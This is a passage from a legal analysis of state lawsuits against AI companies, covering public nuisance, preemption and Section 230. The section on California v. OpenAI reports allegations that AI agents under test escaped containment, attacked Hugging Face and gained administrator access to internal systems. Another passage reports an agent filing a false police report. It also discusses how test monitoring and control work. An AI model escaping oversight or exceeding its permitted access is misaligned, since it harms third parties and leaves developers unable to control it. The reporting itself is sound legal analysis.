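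The interference must also be unreasonable. Judges consider how serious and lasting the harm is, how useful the conduct is, whether it was already illegal and what the defendant knew.

States disagree about how much control a defendant must have over the hazard. In 2008 Rhode Island's supreme court threw out a verdict against makers of lead paint because they no longer controlled the paint by the time it was poisoning children. California courts look instead at whether the defendant created or helped create the hazard. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court there held three companies liable for promoting lead paint decades earlier for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous.

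The remedy, abatement, aims to prevent future harm. The *ConAgra* judgment was meant to pay for finding and removing lead paint, not to compensate children the paint had already harmed. The companies eventually settled for $305 million.

A state can thus act against a hazard without proving thousands of medical histories, and it can protect people who never bought anything from the company. Private plaintiffs can rarely do this because they generally need a special injury, different in kind from the rest of the public's. This requirement is an obstacle for suits like the one described in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, which added a public nuisance claim to three claims about defective design and missing warnings.

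### Tobacco, opioids and e-cigarettes

States have collected large sums after pleading nuisance against makers of mass-market products, but mostly through settlements. In the 1990s, several states included nuisance claims in their suits against tobacco companies. A federal judge dismissed Texas's nuisance claim in 1997, but the companies still settled with Texas. In 1998, they agreed to pay 46 other states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising.

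The clearest defeat came in an opioid case. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards the state's plan to address addiction. The state's supreme court reversed the judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the making, marketing and sale of a lawful product. It found no violation of a public right and noted that a manufacturer does not control how patients use a drug after selling it. The court also doubted that the payment was abatement, because treating addiction would not stop anything the company was doing.

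Ohio's supreme court reached a similar result in 2024 on different grounds. It held that the state's product liability statute had displaced nuisance claims over products, which removed the basis for ordering pharmacy chains to pay two counties $650 million.

Opioid companies agreed to pay more than $50 billion in settlements nationwide. Walgreens settled with Florida for $683 million in 2022, several weeks into a trial. The e-cigarette maker Juul agreed to pay states more than $1 billion, and its agreements with many of them required it to stop showing anyone under 35 in its advertisements.

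The conduct terms in these settlements are modest compared with the payments. The most relevant term for AI companies is a substantive monitoring duty. Three opioid distributors agreed to set up a clearinghouse that combines their data so that suspicious orders from a pharmacy stand out. But the tobacco settlement did not require a safer cigarette, and most of the opioid money was for treatment and prevention. A state could likewise win a large nuisance settlement from a chatbot company and spend it on counsellors without requiring any change to the chatbot.

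### Whether nuisance would replace product law

Almost any dangerous product hurts many people, and a state can describe that as harm to public health. If that were enough to prove a public nuisance, the state could avoid proving a defect or linking the product to each injury. In *Tioga Public School District v. U.S. Gypsum* (1993), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court warned that nuisance would then become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatement*, agreed in 2020 and excluded most product claims from its rule on nuisance.

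States reply that nuisance claims have limits. In California, selling a risky product is not enough, and the lead paint companies lost because they had promoted a use they knew was hazardous. States also point to the remedy. If paint poisons a child, a parent can bring a product claim, but that claim will not get the paint removed from other houses, as a nuisance claim can.

This reply works well when a hazard stays in the community after the sale. It is less convincing for chatbots, because a state that objects to ChatGPT's design can already ask for an injunction under its ban on unfair practices.

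### Count X of Florida's complaint

In Count X, the Florida Attorney General defines a public nuisance broadly, as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". The state relies on common law and two statutes. One of them, section 60.05, lets the attorney general sue to stop a nuisance, but legislators wrote it mainly for buildings and other places, so the claim will probably depend mostly on the common law.

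Florida alleges that the defendants knew or should have known that ChatGPT's design would encourage self-harm, violence, eating disorders, addiction and cognitive decline. It says these harms have imposed severe economic costs on the state, and it seeks money and an injunction.

The state wants the court to declare the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida" a nuisance. Taken literally, ending that nuisance would mean withdrawing ChatGPT from Florida. A judge is very unlikely to order this for a product that millions of residents use lawfully, so the state will have to say which features create the danger.

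Control is another difficulty. In *Penelas*, the case against gun makers that also threatens Florida's product claims, the trial judge rejected the county's nuisance theory partly because the makers did not control how criminals used their guns. OpenAI has more control than a gun maker does after a sale, because it can intervene during a dangerous conversation.

### Which chatbot harms are public

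Most of the harms that Florida lists resemble the landowners' claims in the *Restatement*'s example. A user who follows dangerous medical advice suffers a private injury, and so does a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot, even if many others are harmed in the same way. Deaths by suicide are far graver, but a large number of them does not by itself violate a shared right. Cognitive decline is the weakest item on the list because the state would have trouble proving the injury, and even more trouble proving that it was public.

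Florida can answer that these injuries strain hospitals and schools that everyone uses. Oklahoma's supreme court was not persuaded by that kind of argument. The New Mexico judge who ordered Meta to fund mental health services for young people was more receptive, so states may differ on whether the same harm is a public nuisance or a collection of private injuries.

Violence against strangers fits public nuisance better. A student walking across a campus has not accepted ChatGPT's terms and cannot protect herself with parental controls, and safety in public places is one of the oldest public rights. But a state would need evidence of a continuing danger, and one shooting may not be enough. OpenAI would also argue that the gunman, not the chatbot, interfered with that right.

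Public nuisance best fits harm to systems that the public shares, and the known examples involve agents more than chatbots. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business over incidents in which AI agents had acted without human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that one agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Detectives' time belongs to no one in particular, so when they spend it on a false lead, anyone who needs the police may be worse off.

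### *California v. OpenAI*

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over events in the company's testing programme. The July attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, despite assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than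 80 times during testing. Some agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because California does not say in its introductory allegations how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious most of the incidents were. A brief visit to a forbidden website is much less serious than an attack on a hospital. The state blames OpenAI for the missing information. It served a subpoena on September 30 and says the company "failed to substantially comply", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's description of what it received, which included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

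#### The two legal bases and the relief

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements as well as unfair and unlawful business practices, so it suits the allegation that OpenAI exaggerated its oversight. Section 3494 lets a legally authorized public officer abate a public nuisance. Using both, the state could punish OpenAI for its statements and also make it remove the danger, which a deception claim alone might not do.

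The state wants an injunction, abatement, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and disgorgement, which would require OpenAI to give up money it gained unlawfully. Some reports mention damages, but the complaint's title does not list them.

Unlike the eight states that sued in October, California does not have to connect the Hugging Face attack to misled consumers, because under section 3494 it only needs to show a danger to the public. An Iowa court could also consider the same conduct under different law, through that state's separate count on agent testing.

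#### OpenAI's response

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He also said that the company takes misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards.

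This has some merit as a complaint about fairness, and the nonprofits' decision to sue five developers supports it. But it could backfire as a legal defence, because if every major laboratory knew that agents might escape, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

OpenAI has better arguments about the public right. Like the landowners along the stream, the organisations that its agents are known to have attacked can sue for their own losses. To reach beyond those organisations, California alleges that a future incident could threaten any service that depends on a computer or an internet connection. OpenAI can call that speculation and argue that whatever it has fixed since July no longer needs abating.

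Still, the case resembles a traditional nuisance much more than Florida's does. Long before product liability existed, courts stopped people from storing gunpowder near houses, even when none had exploded. An unreleased model that escapes from a company's own premises is a similar hazard. OpenAI had not sold the model to anybody, so the objection that nuisance would displace product liability law hardly applies, and no user made the final decision to cause harm. OpenAI chose the test, built the environment and could decide when to stop.

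#### Containment and monitoring

If California wins, OpenAI's new duties would mostly concern how it tests models, not how its chatbots converse. The court could require OpenAI to test dangerous models only in environments that outsiders have checked, monitor the tests continuously, halt them when an agent escapes the test environment, and report each escape to the state. The court could base part of this order on OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which calls for continuous monitoring that California alleges the company never put in place.

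The details would still be contentious. Johnson reports that the testing organisation METR and others have told Congress that many leading AI developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test. A court would have to decide whether that counts as oversight or whether trained people must also watch, and how quickly they must be able to shut a test down. A temporary halt is evidently possible, because OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1, the day after California served its subpoena.

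These duties would apply before a model is released, and they would not require ChatGPT to respond differently to a suicidal teenager. They would cover coding agents and research models as well as ChatGPT, and the same theory could apply to a developer that has never offered the public a chatbot.

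## State court, federal court and preemption

Attorneys general and chatbot companies usually fight over which court will hear a case before any judge decides whether ChatGPT is a nuisance or its marketing is deceptive. Attorneys general prefer their state's courts, where judges regularly apply the state's consumer protection statute and the jurors are local. A company facing many states at once has good reasons to prefer federal court. Federal courts can combine similar cases, as they did with the social media suits, so the company argues most points only once. Federal judges also tend to be cautious about extending state law, because they have to predict what the state's supreme court would hold.

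### How Florida's case went to federal court and back

Florida sued OpenAI in state court in Highlands County and asked for a jury. A month later, on July 2, 2026, OpenAI removed the case to the federal court in Fort Pierce, where Judge Aileen Cannon took it over. Companies often remove private suits on the ground that the two sides are citizens of different states. That ground is unavailable against an attorney general, because a state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI had to show that Florida's case arose under federal law.

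OpenAI pointed to Count IV, Florida's claim that breaching COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, is also an unfair practice under state law. It argued that this was really a federal claim and that applying COPPA to "artificial intelligence research services" was a new question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. If the judge had agreed, the other nine counts could have stayed in federal court too.

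Florida called these arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused OpenAI of trying to delay the case, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). The complaint cites COPPA but makes no claim under it, as Breckenridge (2026) noted in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*.

The law favoured keeping Florida's case in state court. A judge decides whether a case is federal by looking at the plaintiff's claims, not the defences the company plans to raise, so OpenAI could not remove the case to federal court by invoking Section 230 or preemption. There are two narrow exceptions. Under *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), a state claim can belong in federal court if it depends on a disputed federal question that matters to the federal system as a whole. But in *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986),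 the US Supreme Court held that a negligence case against a drug company did not become federal because the families suing argued that the company had broken a federal labelling law. Florida's use of COPPA is similar. The other exception, complete preemption, applies when Congress has replaced all state claims on a subject with an exclusive federal one. The Supreme Court has found this in only a few statutes, such as the one governing employee benefit plans.

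In September, Cannon sent the case back to state court. She ruled that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a breach of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). Companies generally can't appeal this kind of ruling, so the Florida dispute over which court hears the case is probably over.

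Removal delayed the state's case by about ten weeks. On September 28 Florida asked the Highlands County court to halt OpenAI's development work, as WLRN reported in *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). A local judge, rather than Cannon, will now decide that request. The remand does not mean that Florida's claims are sound, and OpenAI can still raise all its federal defences in state court.

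Tom's Hardware compared the case with New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which also stayed in state court and ended in large awards against the company. But state courts do not always side with the state; Oklahoma's supreme court, for example, threw out the judgment the state had won in its opioid case.

### Eleven courts and no common appeals court

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 filed in county courts from Maricopa County, Arizona, to Mason County, West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix pointed out that, with Florida's case, nine state courts were set to consider many of the same claims. Cases from Texas and California have since raised that number to eleven. Cannon's ruling does not bind other federal judges, so OpenAI could try to move other cases to federal court, but a complaint that relies entirely on state statutes gives it even weaker grounds for doing so than Florida's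 did.

No appeals court sits above all eleven. Each state's highest court has the final word on its own consumer protection statute, and the US Supreme Court can review only federal questions, such as preemption or free speech, usually after the state's highest court has ruled. If Iowa's and Kansas's courts disagree about whether a safety claim is misleading, no higher court can resolve the disagreement. The Supreme Court could eventually settle the federal defences for every state, but courts might disagree about them for years first.

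Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach pointed to the opioid lawsuits as an example of states coordinating (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Coordinated suits can put a company at a disadvantage even when the courts disagree. In some states, a company that loses on a factual question cannot contest it again when a different plaintiff sues. If one jury found that OpenAI had skipped safety tests it claimed to have run, another state might be able to use that finding. OpenAI could not use a victory against another state, because that state would not have had a chance to argue its side. This gives the company a strong reason to settle with all the states together, as Meta did with most of them.

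OpenAI might still be able to comply with conflicting rulings. If one court ordered age checks and another declined to, the company could check ages everywhere or only in the first state. Compliance would be harder if one state required what another prohibited, for instance if a court ordered alerts to parents that another state's privacy law forbade. Uneven protection seems more likely than contradiction, with teenagers in one state getting safeguards that teenagers in another do not.

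### Three kinds of preemption

The company can argue in either state or federal court that federal law displaces the state's claim. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and courts recognise three ways it can override state law.

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. No federal statute does this for AI in general. COPPA's preemption clause displaces only state liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal rules. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the clause allows state claims over conduct that COPPA forbids. Florida alleges such conduct in Count IV. A state law that contradicted COPPA's rules for children under 13 would be more vulnerable. Section 230 also has a preemption clause, which companies can invoke against both general laws and AI statutes.

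Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A chatbot company would have trouble showing that it can't obey both, since no federal law forbids it from checking ages or directing a suicidal user to help. The obstruction argument is more flexible. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued because her car had no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the Supreme Court held that her claim was preempted because it would have taken away that choice. A chatbot company would need to find a similar federal rule that protected its freedom to choose a design, and a president's preference for light regulation does not count as one.

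Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. Nuclear safety is the usual example. Even there, the Supreme Court in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) allowed punitive damages under state law after a plant contaminated a worker with plutonium. Federal law on chatbots is far less thorough, so a field preemption argument is weak against a general consumer protection statute and not much stronger against a law written for companion chatbots.

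### Why a general law against deception is harder to displace

State laws, both general and AI-specific, are fairly safe from preemption now, but Congress could change that by passing a law that limits what states can do about AI. Two tobacco cases suggest that deception claims would probably survive such a law.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. The court held that the law blocked claims that advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but not claims that the company had lied, because those depended on a duty not to deceive that applies to every business. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), the court extended this reasoning to Maine's UDAP statute and let smokers sue over advertising for "light" cigarettes. By the same reasoning, a federal ban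 on state AI rules would leave a state free to sue a chatbot company for lying about its safety tests.

However, the protection depends on how Congress words the ban. In the late 1980s, attorneys general planned to use their consumer protection statutes against misleading airfare advertisements. Congress had barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" airline rates, routes or services, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court held that the ban covered general laws against deception. If Congress barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" AI models, the states' suits against OpenAI could fail for the same reason.

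A new federal law would be more likely to preempt unfairness claims than deception claims, even though unfairness claims are more likely to make chatbots safer. A state that calls sycophancy unfair and asks a judge to order different tuning is using a general statute to create a rule about AI, and a company could reasonably argue that Congress meant to stop this kind of regulation.

### The executive order and the Justice Department

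On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot displace state law by order alone, so Trump mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, including on the grounds that the laws conflict with federal rules or unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws.

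The FTC was to issue a policy statement explaining when federal law against deception displaces state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The main targets were laws such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force models to give false answers. A company could try to extend the theory to safety laws by arguing that making a chatbot withhold accurate but dangerous information alters a truthful output. That argument would be weak, because refusing to answer does not deceive anyone. Courts also would not have to follow the FTC's view. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the FDA's statement that its rules displaced state lawsuits.

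Trump also asked officials to draft a national law that would preempt state AI laws conflicting with his policy. According to *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*, by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the draft was to leave child safety, data centres, and state governments' own use of AI to the states. EPIC objected in *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) that Trump had adopted no specific AI policies to replace the state laws.

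The child safety exception limits only what officials may propose to Congress, so it does not stop the Justice Department from challenging a state law that protects children. The department can ask a court to strike down a chatbot statute, but it would struggle to attack the statutes behind most of the suits against OpenAI, because laws such as general bans on deception contain no AI provisions to strike down.

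#### xAI's suit against Minnesota

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on July 27, 2026, to challenge a state law banning AI tools that make realistic images of people's intimate parts from ordinary photographs. The law took effect on August 1 and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

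xAI lost the first round. The judge refused to block the law on July 31 because the company had waited until three days before it took effect to ask. On September 4 he refused again, mainly because of the delay and because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He also found that the balance of hardships "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

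xAI has appealed. Its case relies on the First Amendment rather than preemption, so the ruling does not settle whether federal law displaces state AI statutes. It does show that the Justice Department's support is not enough to win a quick injunction, and that a company that wants to stop a new state law should sue soon after it passes.

### Bills in Congress

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The House version exempted requirements under generally applicable laws if they treated AI like comparable non-AI systems. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

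Congress has kept trying since. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Two drafts matter most for the states, though Congress does not appear to have passed either.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

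The word "targeting" is much narrower than "relating to" in the airline law. Preemption under that wording would threaten state laws on how companies train and test models, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. General laws against deception would probably survive because they don't target a particular technology. Companion chatbot statutes might too, because they mostly regulate how finished products interact with users. California's nuisance suit is harder to classify because the state relies on an old statute unrelated to AI but wants a court to make OpenAI change how it develops models.

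Senate negotiators are considering a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal duty of care could do more for safety than anything the states have won from a chatbot company so far, but that would depend heavily on who could enforce it. Congress let states enforce COPPA, and a similar provision in this bill would keep attorneys general involved even if their states' AI laws were overridden.

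### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of a national rule argue that companies cannot build a different model for every state, and that fifty sets of rules would hurt small companies most. They also argue that without a national rule, the strictest state can in effect set policy for everyone. Some supporters would still leave room for protections like the ones attorneys general want. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's order, says a federal framework should distinguish child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

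Attorneys general mainly object that Congress keeps proposing to remove state laws without replacing them. In May 2025, 40 of them, from both parties, made this argument in a letter opposing the ten-year ban. Law360 describes attorneys general from both parties as filling a void left by the White House's light-touch approach. The history of social media supports their objection, since state lawsuits, not Congress, led to the limits on teenagers' use of Instagram.

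The case for uniform national rules is strongest for the testing and training of models, which happen once for the whole country. A developer cannot easily run tests that one state requires and another bans. The case is weak for deception, because a company can be truthful in every state without difficulty. Age limits and crisis protocols fall in between, because a company can vary them by location, but at a cost.

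### Regulating other states' commerce

Even without a federal statute, a company can argue that a state is regulating business in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against such commerce or burden it too heavily.

This objection is weaker than it used to be. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The court refused to invalidate a law merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. A state that requires age checks for its own residents should be able to defend that rule, even if OpenAI finds it simpler to introduce them nationwide.

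States have less power to punish conduct that took place elsewhere and was lawful there. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker in order to change its lawful practices in other states. Arkansas and Florida have asked for a halt to OpenAI's testing and development, much of which presumably happens in California. Those requests are much more open to this objection than an order about how ChatGPT interacts with teenagers in Little Rock or Miami. The objection is weaker against California, which is suing over tests run by a company headquartered in San Francisco.

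## Section 230 and text written by a model

Section 230 has been internet companies' most successful federal defense against claims under state law. Congress passed it in 1996, a year after a New York judge ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. That ruling gave services a reason not to moderate at all, so Congress protected them whether they moderated or not.

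Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and intellectual property, but none for an attorney general's ordinary suit under a consumer protection statute. If Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes, states and families will lose many of their claims over harmful replies. No appeals court appears to have decided whether it does.

### The three-part test

The law's central sentence is only 26 words long. It prohibits courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider." An information content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Courts turn this into a test with three parts, and a company has to satisfy all of them:

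1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, which includes almost any website or app.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information.
3. Someone else provided the information.

A chatbot company easily satisfies the first part. It can often satisfy the second, because a family that sues over a reply usually seeks to hold the company responsible for its content. Most disputes about a chatbot's words will therefore depend on whether those words came from someone else.

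A company that invokes Section 230 has the burden of proving that it applies. In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that a plaintiff can defeat an early motion to dismiss by alleging facts that might affect whether Section 230 applies. One such factual question is how much of a chatbot's reply came from the model and how much from the user's prompt.

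Section 230 also became less useful to companies in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in the states' case against Meta. The court held that the law is a defence against liability rather than an immunity from lawsuits, according to Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*. Meta therefore could not appeal immediately when the trial judge rejected the defence. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) objects that services will now have to fight long and expensive cases that they would eventually win. For chatbot companies sued in California's federal courts, an appeals court might not consider the issue until after a trial. State courts have their own rules, and Massachusetts's highest court let Meta appeal on Section 230 before trial, according to *With Opinions Like This, Congress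 Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*.

### Responsible "in whole or in part"

*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) is the leading case on who counts as a creator. The website matched people looking for roommates. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings to show them. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the questionnaire or the filtering, because the company had built the alleged discrimination into both. The court held that Section 230 did protect an open comments box, even though some users wrote discriminatory things in it.

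The court's test was whether the company contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Correcting a user's spelling is not enough. But if a user writes that a man did not steal a painting and an editor deletes the word "not", the editor has made the sentence defamatory.

Because the statute includes anyone responsible "in part", two parties can be responsible for the same text. To win, a chatbot company has to show that its model added nothing that made the reply unlawful, not just that the user contributed to it.

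Two 2025 decisions collected in Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* suggest that a company may lose Section 230 protection even when others supplied the raw material or made the product. LiveRamp, a data company, allegedly compiled and sold profiles of people. A federal judge treated it as a provider of the profiles, although the underlying information came from elsewhere. The government sued EZ Lynk, which ran a kind of app store for car software, over programs that defeat emissions controls. A federal appeals court allowed the suit to continue because EZ Lynk had allegedly recruited the programs' makers and worked with them. Goldman, a law professor who generally favours a broad Section 230, criticises the EZ Lynk ruling because most app stores work with developers.

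### The argument against immunity

The simplest argument against applying Section 230 to a chatbot's reply is that the model composes it. A user may type one line and receive several paragraphs that nobody has written before. Justice Neil Gorsuch made this point in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting other people's content, and he assumed that Section 230 would not protect such output. His remark is not a holding, and the court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

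Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that if someone challenges content that ChatGPT created, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Brown 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Courts give little weight to what a legislator says about a statute decades later. But Cox is not hostile to the law, and he supported Google's side in *Gonzalez*, so his view that it does not cover chatbots is more telling than the same view from a critic would be.

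The law's purpose also offers an argument against immunity. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim cannot sue Meta but can sue the user. If a chatbot invents the accusation, there may be no other author. Law professor Eugene Volokh warned in 2023 that immunity would then leave the victim with nobody to sue. A company could reply that the chatbot is the other content provider, but the statute requires a "person or entity", and a model is neither under current law. Proposals to give AI some legal status may not help the company either. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials have proposed corporate personhood for firms that run autonomously, which is different from recognising a chatbot as a separate author.

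### The argument for immunity

Companies can argue that a model's text derives from other people's, since the model was trained on their writing and responds to a user's prompt. The statute's definition of an interactive computer service also includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A summary is a kind of digest, so Congress apparently expected protected services to do more than pass on documents unchanged.

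Some courts have protected software that converts information from one form into another. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), locksmiths complained that Google's maps showed fraudulent competitors at false locations. Google's software had turned the addresses those competitors supplied into map pins. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 applied because the pins came from the competitors' information and the software treated honest and dishonest businesses alike.

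Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, apply similar reasoning to generative AI. They argue that its output depends on what the user asks for, and that the tool works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. This argument is good when a user tells a chatbot to write a threatening letter, but weaker when the user asks an innocent question, because the harmful part then comes from the model.

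The argument that a model only rearranges what it has read would also excuse libel by human writers. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, draws on Volokh's point that human writers also rearrange words they have encountered, yet nobody excuses their libels. A chatbot's neutrality is also doubtful because, unlike a map pin, it has been tuned by its company to prefer some replies to others.

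The practical case for immunity is that useful services might disappear without it. Brown argues that smaller companies in particular may judge the legal risk too great. A company cannot predict every reply, and people can work hard to provoke a bad one. Jess Miers, a law professor who thinks chatbots generally fall outside Section 230, says it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. She proposes a new immunity designed for generative AI. That would be a better fit than the existing law, which gives companies no reason to add safeguards because it protects them whether or not they are careful.

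### The closest rulings

#### Recommendations and moderation

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, let her mother's suit continue because it held that choosing and promoting the video was TikTok's own expression, even though another user had made it. If that is right, a company is even more clearly responsible for sentences its own model composes.

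But other appeals courts disagree with *Anderson* about recommendations. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites *Force v. Facebook* (2019) and *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which courts protected algorithms that promoted users' content. A chatbot plaintiff's case does not depend on *Anderson* being right, because a chatbot generates new text rather than choosing among existing posts.

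In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled for the company, holding that a platform does not lose Section 230's protection by using AI to moderate its users' content. The ruling may help a company that uses a model to remove posts or block accounts. It does little to settle whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies, because the AI in *Ryan* moderated content that other people had written.

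#### Advertisements that Meta's AI rewrote

*Forrest v. Meta* (2024) was more relevant. Scammers impersonated the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest in cryptocurrency advertisements on Facebook. Forrest alleged that Meta's tools helped determine what the advertisements looked like, partly by using generative AI to tailor them to their audience. The judge refused to dismiss the case because the extent of Meta's contribution was a disputed question of fact.

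Judge Richard Seeborg went further in *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in San Francisco on March 24, 2026. The plaintiffs lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images to make an advertisement more effective.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Seeborg cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool produced variations on the request and new lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided the offending content. Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' "inspiration" but concluded that the new language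 was "still the creation of Meta."

On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth*, a similar case brought by financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used. Those plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, not that its AI helped write them. The judge, the company and the type of fraud were the same in both cases, which makes the distinction between spreading content and helping to write it unusually clear. A chatbot that writes a reply is much more like the tool in *Bouck*.

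*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 protects a model's verbatim copies of other people's material but not anything new. Baran and colleagues consider that too harsh on Meta. They say Seeborg could have found that Meta contributed materially to the advertisements without calling it their creator. The label matters because someone who only helps a fraud is usually liable only if they know about it, whereas the creator of a false advertisement can sometimes be liable without knowing it is false. The label could also help attorneys general, who usually do not have to prove intent.

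*Bouck* is not a strong precedent, however. Like the ruling in *Garcia*, it is one trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss. Seeborg dismissed the case in June because a federal law bars certain state-law class actions over securities fraud. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped make the false statements, but that allegation brought their claims within the securities law. Most chatbot cases do not involve securities, so that law should not bar them.

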